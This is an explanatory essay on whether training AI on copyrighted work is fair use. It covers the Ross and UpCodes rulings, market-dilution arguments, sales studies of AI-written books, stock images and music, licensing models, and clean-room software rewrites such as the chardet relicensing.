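On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The case concerned a small company, Ross Intelligence, and the legal search engine, a much older kind of product.

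Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, which lawyers use to find court opinions. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of an opinion's points of law, each linked to the relevant passage. Ross Intelligence wanted to let lawyers ask questions in plain language and get back passages from opinions. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The writers used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" answer was usually the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial judge found that 2,243 headnotes had been copied so clearly that no reasonable juror could disagree.

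Ross's program searched about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns, and answered customers with passages quoted from them. It never showed customers a headnote, so every answer would have passed a test of form.

Ross lost on the first factor because its product and Westlaw did much the same job. The judges accepted that training an AI program is a slightly different use from publishing headnotes. But they saw training as an intermediate step towards a competing research service, and described the use as "minimally transformative at best" (reported in Jacobs 2026, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work...*). This reasoning closely follows *Warhol* in focusing on the products' shared purpose.

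At the June hearing in the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026), Ross's lawyer had spoken only a few sentences when Judge Restrepo interrupted with "Talk to me about Factor 4", according to the transcript. Factor 4 of the fair use test is the effect on the market for the original. The evidence of that effect was much more concrete than in *Kadrey*. Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would be a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Montgomery-Reeves stressed that Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw, held that its use was not fair and affirmed the trial judge's ruling.

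Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, had made that ruling. He found that the fourth factor favored Thomson Reuters because Ross meant to build a market substitute for Westlaw and because of the effect on a potential market for AI training data. The second reason conflicts with Chhabria's view that lost training fees don't count as market harm.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Is Not Fair Use* reports that Bibas counted the hidden headnotes in Ross's favor on the third factor, which depends on how much of the work reaches the public. Hiding them did not help Ross on the fourth factor, because Westlaw loses a customer who switches to Ross whether or not Ross shows any headnotes.

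*Ross* therefore helps authors because it is an appeals court decision against a company whose product showed people no protected expression, but it helps less with the rest of their case. Ross's program produced no new text, and the Third Circuit took care to distinguish the case from those about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes involve little creativity and that Ross competed more directly with the work it copied than the large AI companies do. A novelist who complains of dilution also usually can't name the rival that took their customers, as Thomson Reuters could.

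Ross built a tool for a single job, the same one Westlaw did, and lost on the first factor, while Meta won on it with a tool for almost any job. A general model can compete with romances, gardening guides and news reports all at once, so if judges look only at purpose, a company improves its position by building a product that can replace more kinds of work. Chhabria partly saw this problem and suggested that training would be less transformative if a company designed its model to produce competing works.

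The same appeals court reached the opposite result in April 2026, in *ASTM v. UpCodes*. ASTM writes technical standards, and governments make some of them law by citing them in building codes. UpCodes posted these standards word for word in a searchable online database. The judges held that this was probably fair use because UpCodes had the distinct purpose of telling people "only what the law is", according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

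Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* describes the fourth fair use factor as about even, leaning slightly towards UpCodes. People in the building industry want the latest standards, but the law often refers to older ones, so the free copies replaced fewer sales than one might expect. The public also benefits from being able to read the law for free, and ASTM had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market.

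UpCodes will probably win even though it showed people complete copies, while Ross lost despite showing them none. A judge who looked only at form would have ruled the other way in both cases. The comparison is imperfect because UpCodes was publishing the law, which most defendants don't do. The *UpCodes* ruling is also provisional, since the judges only upheld a refusal to order UpCodes to stop before trial (Robertson, 2026, *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*).

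### Objections to dilution

The next ruling on dilution may come from Judge Stein in New York, who is hearing the combined lawsuits of authors, news publishers and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. The cases were still pending in late November 2026. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 amicus briefs, submissions from outsiders who want to influence the decision. Of these, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither side. At least 44 of the 56 discuss dilution. Stein has not yet certified the proposed class of book authors, which would let them sue as a group.

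*Kadrey*, *Bartz* and *Ross* don't bind Stein, because New York is in a different appeals circuit, the Second. In 2024 the Second Circuit held that the Internet Archive had harmed publishers by letting people download identical copies of their books. It didn't need sales data because it considered the harm self-evident. Chhabria declined to make the same inference about dilution. A judge who infers harm from identical copies has to assume only that some people will take a free book instead of paying for it. To infer harm from dilution, the judge must also assume that people will use this particular model to write books, that readers will choose those books over the plaintiff's, and that copying made the model better at writing them.

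The most common objection is that dilution is just competition. Authors Alliance, a group that supports authors who favour broad access to their work, argues that the fourth factor covers uses that replace protected expression, "not new works that compete for the same readers". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives the example of readers who buy AI-assisted romances instead of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton*. If those romances don't infringe, Quinn has no right to keep them off the market.

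This objection is strong because copyright law already gives Quinn the characters and scenes she invented, but not the Regency romance genre. If a judge counts sales lost to other Regency romances as harm, she gets some control over the genre anyway. Those other books also give readers more choice, which copyright is supposed to promote.

Supporters of the dilution theory reply that their claim is against a company that copied *Bridgerton* without paying, and that nobody is asking to ban the rival romances. If the company hadn't copied anything, the fourth factor would never arise. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns for more competition, argues that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem.

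The reply is right about whom the authors are suing, but it doesn't show that sales lost to lawful books should count against the copier. Suppose a novelist photocopies a library's entire romance shelf, studies the copies at home and writes a new romance. The photocopying may well infringe, but few people would say it becomes worse if the new romance sells well. To treat a language model differently, a judge has to rely on scale, as Chhabria did, or on the fact that the model's ability to write comes directly from the copied expression. Scale seems the better ground, because the novelist learned from copied expression too.

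Sag (2026) raises a different difficulty in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, arguing that individual rights are a poor fit for the "speculative collective harms" of dilution. A copyright gives one author rights in one work, but a flood of machine-written romances harms romance writers as a group and comes from training on an enormous number of books. If OpenAI had left out any one of those books, the flood would have been much the same, so it is hard for any single author to say that the copying of their book caused the loss. The brief cites a 2026 paper by Dai and Gifford on image models, *Outputs of Generative Diffusion Models Are Often Unattributable*.

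Authors can cite *Campbell*, under which judges consider what would happen if similar conduct became widespread. If every developer may copy every book, the combined effect could be large even when each book contributes very little. If judges ignored that combined effect, a company could escape liability by copying so many books that no single one mattered. This is a good answer to the charge that the harm is too small, but a judge who finds harm to romance writers in general must still decide how much of it one author suffered, and copyright law has no established way of doing so. Sag's objection is the hardest of these to answer.

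Sag doesn't rule out every loss of this kind, since the same brief accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in appropriate circumstances. This is a notable concession, because Sag had argued in a 2024 article that only infringing outputs should count. Chhabria took the distinction between direct and indirect substitution from that article. The word "expressive" suggests that the lost readers must have been looking for something in an author's expression, not just for facts or another book in the genre. A possible case is a company that trains a model on one novelist's books and sells it as a source of more novels like them. The harm would then fall on an identifiable author, so the collective problem would largely disappear.

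Authors Alliance also worries that the rule would spread beyond AI, because "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". If a judge accepts dilution today because of language models, lawyers can later use that precedent against others who copy in order to make something new. For example, a university might copy thousands of articles to build a research tool, and the tool might help people write competing articles. Authors themselves rely on fair use for research and quotation, so a wider notion of market harm could hurt the people it is meant to help.

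The reply is that the dilution theory has limits. The defendant must have copied protected works, the effect on the market must be substantial, and Chhabria thought that nonprofit training for purposes such as medical research might be fair even if it caused some dilution. On this view, no earlier technology would have qualified. But "substantial" has no fixed threshold, and other tools will fall somewhere between a photocopier and a language model. The warning is a reason for judges to define the limits carefully when they first apply the theory. It is a weaker reason to reject the theory, because the same warning would apply to almost any legal response to a new technology.

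In a brief for the plaintiffs, unions in the creative industries also quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre fiction authors would worry more "about us substituting for them on Amazon" as the models improved. In *Ross*, the company's intention to replace Westlaw counted heavily. One employee's prediction is much weaker evidence than an advertising campaign, but it suggests that someone at OpenAI saw substitution as a likely result of its work.

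### The three-step test

Most countries have no general defence like fair use. They list specific exceptions instead, such as those for quotation, teaching or data mining, and international treaties limit what they may put on the list. Under the *three-step test*, which appears in the Berne Convention and the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, an exception must

1. apply only in certain special cases,
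2. not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and
3. not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the author or other rights holder.

The second step tests for substitution. A World Trade Organization panel applied this step in 2000 to an American law that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. The panel held that an exception conflicts with normal exploitation if the exempted uses compete economically with the ways owners usually make money from the right.

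Applying this to AI raises the same dispute as in the American cases. The exception would cover the copying done in training, and a copy in a data centre doesn't compete with a book in a shop. The machine-written romance does compete, but it needs no exception because it copies nothing. A government that looks only at the training copies will therefore find little conflict with book sales, though it may find one with licensing. If it also considers the model's output, the dilution objection fits more easily under the third step, which concerns how much harm to authors is unreasonable. Governments have to settle this when they write the exception, before any particular author can show them lost sales.

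## Do AI-generated works take sales from human ones?

AI-generated works have taken sales from human ones in at least one market. When a large stock-image platform began to accept AI-generated pictures, sales of human-made ones fell. The evidence on books is less settled. One group of researchers found that human-written novels earned less as AI books spread, while another found that use of human-written books held steady. Nobody has yet shown how many sales a particular author lost, which a judge would want to know in a dispute over market dilution.

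### How economists measure substitution

Economists call two products substitutes if people buy more of one when the other becomes more expensive. The *cross-price elasticity* measures the strength of this response as the percentage change in sales of one product divided by the percentage change in the price of the other. If a 10% rise in the price of AI-written romances increases a shop's weekly sales of human-written ones from 1,000 to 1,020, or by 2%, the elasticity is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. An elasticity of zero means that buyers treat the two products as unrelated.

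The *diversion ratio*, the share of a new product's sales taken from an old one, is closer to what an author wants to know. Suppose the shop sold 1,000 human-written romances a week before AI romances arrived, and now sells 900 of them along with 400 AI romances. If nothing else changed, the AI books took 100 sales from the human ones, so the diversion ratio is 100 ÷ 400 = 25%. The other 300 sales expanded the market. At that ratio, the 50,000 romances that Coral Hart says she sold would have taken 12,500 sales from other writers, and at 80% they would have taken 40,000.

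Market share is a poor guide to either measure. In the example, human writers' share of romance sales falls from 100% to 69%, although they lose only a tenth of their sales. If they lost none, their share would still fall to 71%.

A product that looks like a substitute can also increase sales of the original. Google's book-scanning project put free digital copies online, which could have replaced sales of printed books. Nagaraj and Reimers, in *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*, found that the project significantly increased demand for the printed versions, partly because it helped readers discover them. Researchers therefore have to measure how an apparent substitute affects sales.

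### The evidence missing from *Kadrey*

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in the Northern District of California, the authors cited reports that AI-written books were flooding Amazon. Judge Chhabria replied that these reports left four questions open:

1. Can Llama, the model in the case, produce such books, or will it soon be able to?
2. What are the AI-written books, and do they compete with the plaintiffs' books, such as Sarah Silverman's memoir?
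3. How much do they reduce sales of the books they compete with, and will the effect grow?
4. How does the threat to the authors compare with the threat in a world where developers can't copy their books?

Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect shortly afterwards on sales of the plaintiffs' books or of other books in the training data. This is weak evidence against dilution. People could already write books with ChatGPT, so one more model may have added little to the competition, and anyone who used Llama 3 needed time to produce and sell a book. The testimony still counted in Meta's favour because the plaintiffs offered no figures of their own.

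### Which version do readers prefer?

AI books can take sales from human ones only if readers will accept them. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked graduates and students of leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions. Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The readers were 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

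In a second round, the researchers *fine-tuned* ChatGPT separately for 30 of the authors, which means that they trained it further on each author's complete works. The table gives the odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passage, and a ratio below 1 means that they favoured the human one.

| Readers | Question | Ordinary prompting | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
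| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Trained writers | Better written | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 | 5.42 |

Odds ratios can make a preference look larger than it is. The 8.16 in the table corresponds to trained writers choosing the AI passage about 74% of the time, and the 1.87 to about 58%. General readers chose passages from fine-tuned AI 80% of the time for style and 70% for quality.

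Trained writers came to prefer the AI's prose once the model had been trained on the author's books; general readers had preferred it even before that. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons judges gave in a companion study. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while trained writers looked at narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. A publisher of light fiction could succeed by satisfying only general readers.

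Fine-tuning was also cheap, at a median cost of $81 per author for the extra training and 100,000 words of raw text. That is about 0.3% of what the trained writers said they would charge for a novel of the same length, though it does not include the human work of turning raw text into a coherent novel. The models did no better for authors with more published text, so an author with only a few books may be no safer than a prolific one.

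A reader's preference for a 450-word AI passage doesn't show that a human author would lose a sale. The readers paid nothing and had to pick one of two passages, whereas a shopper can buy neither. They saw no cover, price, reviews or author's name, and many people choose a novel because they know who wrote it. A passage that short also can't show whether the plot holds together for 300 pages. The human passages were imitations too, so readers who preferred the AI's version of Han Kang were comparing it with a student's version rather than with one of her novels.

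The experiment shows that a model can write prose good enough to compete, and that copying a particular author's books makes its imitations of that author much better, but it can't show whether anyone would buy these imitations instead of the author's own work.

### Sales and revenue of AI-written novels

Three of the researchers behind these experiments later helped collect the kind of sales data missing from *Kadrey*. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels, mostly romance, fantasy and crim​e, that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. A major publisher supplied daily sales figures. The researchers ran the full text of each book through Pangram, a program that estimates which passages AI wrote, and classed a book as having "substantial AI text" if Pangram flagged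 more than a quarter of it.

Such books made up 20% of titles but only 12.1% of copies sold and 11.3% of revenue in the period around their release. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of titles and earned 72.5% of revenue. The typical AI book therefore sold poorly, but some did very well. The most successful earned $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, before Amazon's commission.

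AI books also moved up the rankings. For each genre and week, Chakrabarty and colleagues listed the 25 best-ranked books in their sample. At the start of 2023, almost none of the listed books contained any AI text, but by the second quarter of 2026 about 40% did. Because each list has only 25 places, every AI book that enters pushes another book out. However, the lists cover only the sampled books and don't measure how many sales a displaced book lost.

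In the most dramatic comparison, between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of released books grew 38.3-fold and the number selling at least one copy in the quarter grew 19.2-fold, but quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Each book seems to earn much less on average.

Much of that pattern comes from how the sample was built. It contains only books released since January 2023, so the starting catalogue is a single quarter's releases. If authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would still have grown 13-fold by the thirteenth quarter. Average revenue per book would also have fallen, because most books sell best when they are new. Suppose 100 books come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 books earn $220,000 between them, or about $169 each. That is 83% less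 than the first-quarter average of $1,000, even though new books earn as much as before.

In a comparison that avoids this problem, Chakrabarty and colleagues measured what each book earned from any advance orders and from its release to day 90, and compared books by year of release. Revenue per selling book rose in 2024 and then fell, ending lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 ones in six of the eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so weak AI titles lowering the average can't fully explain the fall.

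This is the strongest evidence so far that AI books reduce what human novelists earn, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Human authors may also have released more books, or readers may have lost interest in certain genres. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that revenue per human-written book rose by 35% in fantasy and horror, the genre where AI books appeared latest and were least common, which counts against a decline across the whole market. But that is only one genre, and it may have become more fashionable. They describe their comparisons as associational, meaning that the comparisons show what changed together but not what caused the change.

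They also found that books with no AI text held about 88% of the top-25 positions where AI books were rarest and about 63% where they were most common. Some of this difference is arithmetic, like the fall in market share in the romance shop, because AI books will take more of the positions when they make up more of the catalogue, even if they are no better at attracting readers.

Another weakness of the sales study is that its detector may miss some AI-generated books. In the reading experiment, Pangram caught 97% of the passages written with ordinary prompts but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a newer version for the sales study, and its developer reports very low error rates, but those rates don't show how well it catches models fine-tuned on a single author. Some of the most skilful AI books may therefore be in the "no AI text" group. If they sell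 well, human authors' earnings have fallen further than the figures suggest, whereas poor sales would account for part of the measured fall.

### Do successful AI books borrow more?

Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for a link between the books' sales and their use of rare expressions, which they defined as runs of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web. Such expressions covered 45.0% of the text of the 50 top-earning AI books and 37.7% of the text of the 50 top-earning books with no AI text. Among the 200 top-earning AI books, those with more of these expressions earned more. There was no clear relationship among the human-written ones, but this difference between the two groups was only marginally significant.

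This finding does little to help an author prove copying. One of the rare expressions was "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water", a variation on a stock phrase that no novelist could plausibly claim to own. Human-written bestsellers also contain many of these expressions, about twice as many as prize-winning novels, which averaged 19.1%. The researchers say that their measure can't establish copying from any particular book. AI novels may owe some of their success to familiar turns of phrase, but a judge comparing one with a single earlier novel might still find no infringement.

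### A study that found no displacement

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about a larger market. They estimated that monthly releases of English-language ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and found AI text in more than half of 2025 releases. They had no sales figures, so they used the number of customer ratings to estimate a book's readership. Books with AI text attracted about 61% fewer ratings than human-written books of the same category and month. The number of human-written books stayed roughly constant, and so did the number of ratings they received.

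Authors who had been publishing before 2023 also released more books than before. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), the latest version of the study, reports that their output of books without AI stayed stable, so the extra books must have come from working with AI. But an author who keeps writing has not necessarily kept her income. Someone who now has to publish three books to earn what one used to bring in would count as a success in these figures.

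Both research groups may be right. Reimers and Waldfogel covered 30 categories, from cookbooks to law, and included books from established publishers. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked only at self-published genre fiction, where Chhabria had suspected readers might be happy with AI-written books. Revenue can also fall because of lower prices, which wouldn't show up in a count of ratings. The revenue data are better evidence of what genre novelists earn, but Reimers and Waldfogel's figures are better for judging whether people have stopped writing books, and so far they haven't.

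Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated that AI books raised *consumer surplus*, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. This figure depends on σ, a number in their model for how similar people find different books. A new book mostly attracts people who would have read another book if σ is close to 1, and people who would have read nothing if it is close to 0. Because new books are a small part of what people could choose in this model, σ is roughly the diversion ratio.

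They set σ at 0.443, a value from their earlier study of online reviews, and so assume that about 44% of an AI book's readers would otherwise have read another new book. The gain to readers is 9.8% with σ at 0.25 and 3.2% with σ at 0.75. Readers can gain from AI books even while human authors lose readers to them, so the 7% gain is not evidence against substitution.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. In January 2026, before using AI detection, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half. The 7% in the May version covers a single year, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the latest version describes the gain only as modest.

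### Images

The best evidence of substitution comes from stock images, the pictures that journalists and businesses license for articles and advertisements. In December 2022 one of the largest platforms announced that it would accept AI-generated images, but not in searches for brands such as Starbucks or Gucci, where it feared legal trouble. The branded searches gave Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, a natural comparison group, because other changes on the platform affected them too. They collected about 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms and compared the change in sales in the categories open to AI images with the change in the branded ones.

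Goldberg and Lam estimate that total sales in the open categories rose by about 48% after AI images arrived, while sales of human-made images fell by about 32%. The number of new human-made images fell by about 20%, and the number of artists contributing them by about 22%. (These percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates.) The human-made images still being uploaded were also less likely to sell, so the drop in sales did not come only from artists leaving.

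These figures suggest a diversion ratio of roughly 40%. For every 100 images the platform would otherwise have sold, it sold 148, of which 68 were human-made and 80 AI-made, so human artists lost 32 sales to 80 AI images. The estimates are averages over categories of very different sizes, so the true ratio could be quite different. Goldberg and Lam couldn't calculate a cross-price elasticity because the platform charged the same price for every image.

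Buyers benefited from the change. New images were more varied, and quality rose slightly by Goldberg and Lam's measure, which uses an image's features to predict whether it would have sold before AI arrived. The platform labelled AI images, so buyers knew what they were choosing, unlike many readers of AI novels.

Other research on images is consistent with this. Reimers and Waldfogel contrast their own results with a study of the art site Pixiv, where established anime and manga artists produced less after image generators appeared. Images may be easier to replace than novels because someone who needs a picture of a tennis ball for a website rarely cares who took it. It would be a mistake to apply the 40% figure to novels, because readers often care who wrote them.

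### Music

In music, the number of new AI works is a poor guide to how much they substitute for human ones. The streaming service Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by July 2026, more than half of all new music on its busiest days, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). But AI tracks made up only 1–3% of streams that April, and 85% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning faked to collect royalties, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). If both figures hold, genuine plays of AI tracks made up less than half a percent of all streams.

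A fake stream does not take a listener away from human music, but it can still draw money from a shared royalty pool. Deezer says it withholds payment for the fraudulent streams it detects. It also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so its figures measure how much people listen to AI music when the service does not promote it. Substitution might be far higher on a service that recommended such tracks.

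### Which model, and what did the copying add?

Together, these studies partly answer Chhabria's second and third questions, at least for self-published fiction and stock images. They offer much less evidence about memoirs such as Silverman's. Chhabria's first question remains open because none of the sales data identifies the model behind each work. A novelist suing Meta can therefore use the studies to show that AI books are taking readers, but not that people wrote those books with Llama.

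The fourth question is harder still because it requires a comparison with models that never learned from copyrighted books, and every market study compares a world with AI to a world without it. The fine-tuning experiment comes closest, since the same company's model wrote far more convincing imitations after training on an author's complete works. But that model had probably already learned from many copyrighted books, so the experiment measures only what the extra training added.

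### Could a licence increase substitution?

If authors won on dilution, the likely remedy would be a licence. It would make the copying lawful, but the model's output would still compete with the authors.

Selling work to AI companies might not pay creators very well. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which creators sell their work to a single AI company. With no rival buyers, the company pays too little to encourage the best work. It also prefers typical material to unusual material, so the most original creators lose the most. Dai and colleagues propose that creators bargain together through an intermediary, which would pay them according to what they contribute.

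In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) found a different problem that arises even when payment is generous. They model a platform, such as Shutterstock or Adobe Stock, that sells creators' pictures and also offers an AI trained on them.

To illustrate their model with made-up numbers, suppose a platform has 1,000 customers, two photographers and one price for all human-made pictures. Customers will pay up to $6 for the weaker photographer's work and up to $8 for the stronger one's, but less if the style doesn't suit them, so each photographer loses one customer for every cent the price rises. At $5, the weaker one has 100 customers and the stronger one has 300. An AI picture made to order is worth $7 to every customer, so the platform charges $7 for it. Each photographer receives half of what their pictures earn. Staying on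 the platform costs the weaker one $250 and the stronger one $333.

If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it keeps the whole $7 from each AI picture but only half the price of a human one, so it would like to raise the price of human pictures and push customers towards the AI. But at $5 the weaker photographer earns $250, just enough to stay. At any higher price she would leave and take her pictures out of the training data, which would make the AI's output worth much less. The platform therefore keeps the price at $5 to protect her sales.

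Now suppose the law requires the platform to give half of its AI revenue to the photographers, split equally. The weaker photographer can live on that payment without selling any pictures, so the platform no longer needs to protect her sales. It raises the price of human pictures to $7.50, which is more than anyone will pay for hers.

| | No payment for training data | Payment for training data |
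|---|---|---|
| Price of a human picture | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 100 | 0 |
| Stronger photographer's sales | 300 | 50 |
| AI sales | 600 | 950 |
| Weaker photographer's income after costs | $0 | about $1,410 |
| Stronger photographer's income after costs | about $420 | about $1,520 |

The AI has taken most of the human sales without getting better or cheaper, yet both photographers are richer. Luo and colleagues find more generally that paying creators for data raises their incomes and the total value produced, but leaves consumers worse off. If the AI then improves, a platform that pays for data lets it replace the remaining human sales, while one that doesn't pay keeps protecting them.

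The result depends on several assumptions. If getting what they want from the AI takes a lot of effort, some customers go back to buying pictures made by people. If the platform pays creators according to how much their data improves the AI, those who contribute little may earn too little to stay. The result also requires that the platform need a continuing licence or a steady supply of new work, because a photographer can't threaten to withdraw pictures that the platform is allowed to keep using.

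The model also fits a picture marketplace better than it fits Meta or OpenAI. Meta doesn't sell Richard Kadrey's novels, so it has no reason to protect their sales whether it pays him or not. A licence would give him some income from Meta's AI, but readers could still buy AI-written novels instead of his. That may be good enough if copyright exists to get authors paid, but it is less satisfactory if the aim is to keep people writing new books, since an author may be able to live on payments for old ones.

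## Is software rebuilt from scratch still a copy if it does the same job?

Software rebuilt from scratch usually isn't a copy, even if it does the same job. Copyright protects a program's code as a piece of writing, but it doesn't stop anyone from reproducing what the program does. If a company writes a payroll program that takes every customer from an older one, the older program's owner has no copyright claim unless the company copied protected code.

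Software is the hardest case for a test of substitution because a business needs only one payroll program, so a good rival can replace the original completely. Someone who finishes one romance, by contrast, may well buy another. A judge who treated that replacement of software as harm would outlaw ordinary competition. An inventor can apply to patent a function, but the patent lasts only about twenty years, and the invention must be new and not obvious. If copyright covered function, a programmer could own a way of calculating payroll for most of a century without meeting either requirement.

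### How courts separate code from function

Code is harder to separate from its function than a story is from its facts, because each line is both writing and a working part. American judges usually separate the two with a method from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes, with a component that let it run on different operating systems. One of its former programmers wrote a similar component for Altai and copied about 30% of it from the original. When Computer Associates sued, Altai excluded that programmer and had eight others rewrite the component without the old code, which took about six months. Altai had to pay damages for the first version. The second version did the same job, and the appeals judges had to decide whether it was still a copy.

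The judges compared the programs in three steps. A judge first breaks the original down into layers, from individual lines of code up to its overall purpose. At each layer, the judge removes anything dictated by efficiency, hardware, compatibility with other programs or common practice, along with anything in the public domain. The judge then compares what is left with the new program. This is the substantial similarity test with a much stricter filter. After filtering, the judges found too little in common, and Altai won on the second version of its program.

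Companies usually ship programs as machine code that people can't read, so a rival may have to copy a program to find out how it works. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. It converted the code on Sega's cartridges into readable form, wrote a manual of what the console required, and used the manual to write its own games. The judges held that this copying was fair use, because Accolade had a legitimate reason for it and no other way to reach the parts of the code that copyright didn't protect. They doubted that Sega lost much money from the copying, since a sports fan might buy both companies' football games.

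The substitution was much more direct in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix sold software that let people play PlayStation games on a computer, without Sony's console. Connectix had copied Sony's code repeatedly during development, but the finished product contained none of it. The same appeals court again found fair use. It accepted that Sony might lose console sales, but held that copyright gave Sony no monopoly over devices that play its games.

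In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), Google wanted programmers to be able to write Android apps with commands they already knew from Java. It copied about 11,500 lines of *declaring code*, which names each task and specifies how to call it, and kept them in its product. It wrote its own code to carry out the tasks. The Supreme Court left open whether copyright covers declarations and held that the copying was fair use. Substitution mattered because Google had copied text and needed the fair use defence. The Court thought Android phones were not a market substitute for Oracle's product, which ran mostly on desktop and laptop computers. It also feared that a ruling for Oracle would let the company control skills that programmers had spent years learning.

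### What a clean room proves

A *clean room* is the surest way to avoid a dispute over copying. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) describes the best-known example, Compaq's 1982 clone of the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in program that starts the computer. One team of engineers studied IBM's program and wrote a description of what it did. Another team then wrote a new program using only that description.

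No law requires a clean room, but using one is good evidence that nobody copied. If the second team never saw IBM's code, any similarity must come from the description or from the function the software performs. IBM doesn't own that function or a plain description of it.

A clean-room rewrite used to take several teams weeks or months. Willison reports that AI coding agents can now do a version of this in hours. The work required had protected software owners in practice, though they had no legal right to that protection.

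### The chardet dispute

Chardet is a Python library (code that other programs load) that guesses how a file encodes its text. The same byte can stand for é in a French file and й in a Russian one, and chardet works out which is more likely. Mark Pilgrim adapted it from a detector written for Mozilla and released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a *copyleft* licence. Anyone may use and change the code, but those who share a modified version must do so on the same terms.

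Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012, and it now gets more than 130 million downloads a month. Its LGPL licence kept it out of Python's standard library. According to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), Blanchard said in 2021 that he would change the licence if he could, but saw no way to do it.

On 25 February 2026 he began rewriting chardet with Anthropic's model Claude, and finished in five days. He published the result as version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which lets companies use the code in closed-source products. The release notes call it a "drop-in replacement". Willison's post of 5 March dates the release to 3 March and Pilgrim's public objection to 4 March. However, *You never actually own a project*, a blog post that takes Pilgrim's side, puts the objection two days after the release.

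Pilgrim argued that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. He said the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code, so their rewrite was not a clean-room implementation, and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. Blanchard conceded that he had known the code for over a decade. He replied that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code is independent, and that he could show its independence by measuring the code itself.

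He used JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarism in programming courses. It converts code into tokens, ignoring layout and variable names, and looks for matching sequences, so a student can't hide copying by renaming variables.

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
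| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The highest figure is more useful than the average. The average for 6.0.0 fell to 3.3% because Blanchard had added a lot of new code, even though the old detection code was still there. For 7.0.0 the highest figure is only 1.30% (1.29% in his first reply to Pilgrim), and the matches behind it total 47 tokens of routine code, such as lists of imported modules.

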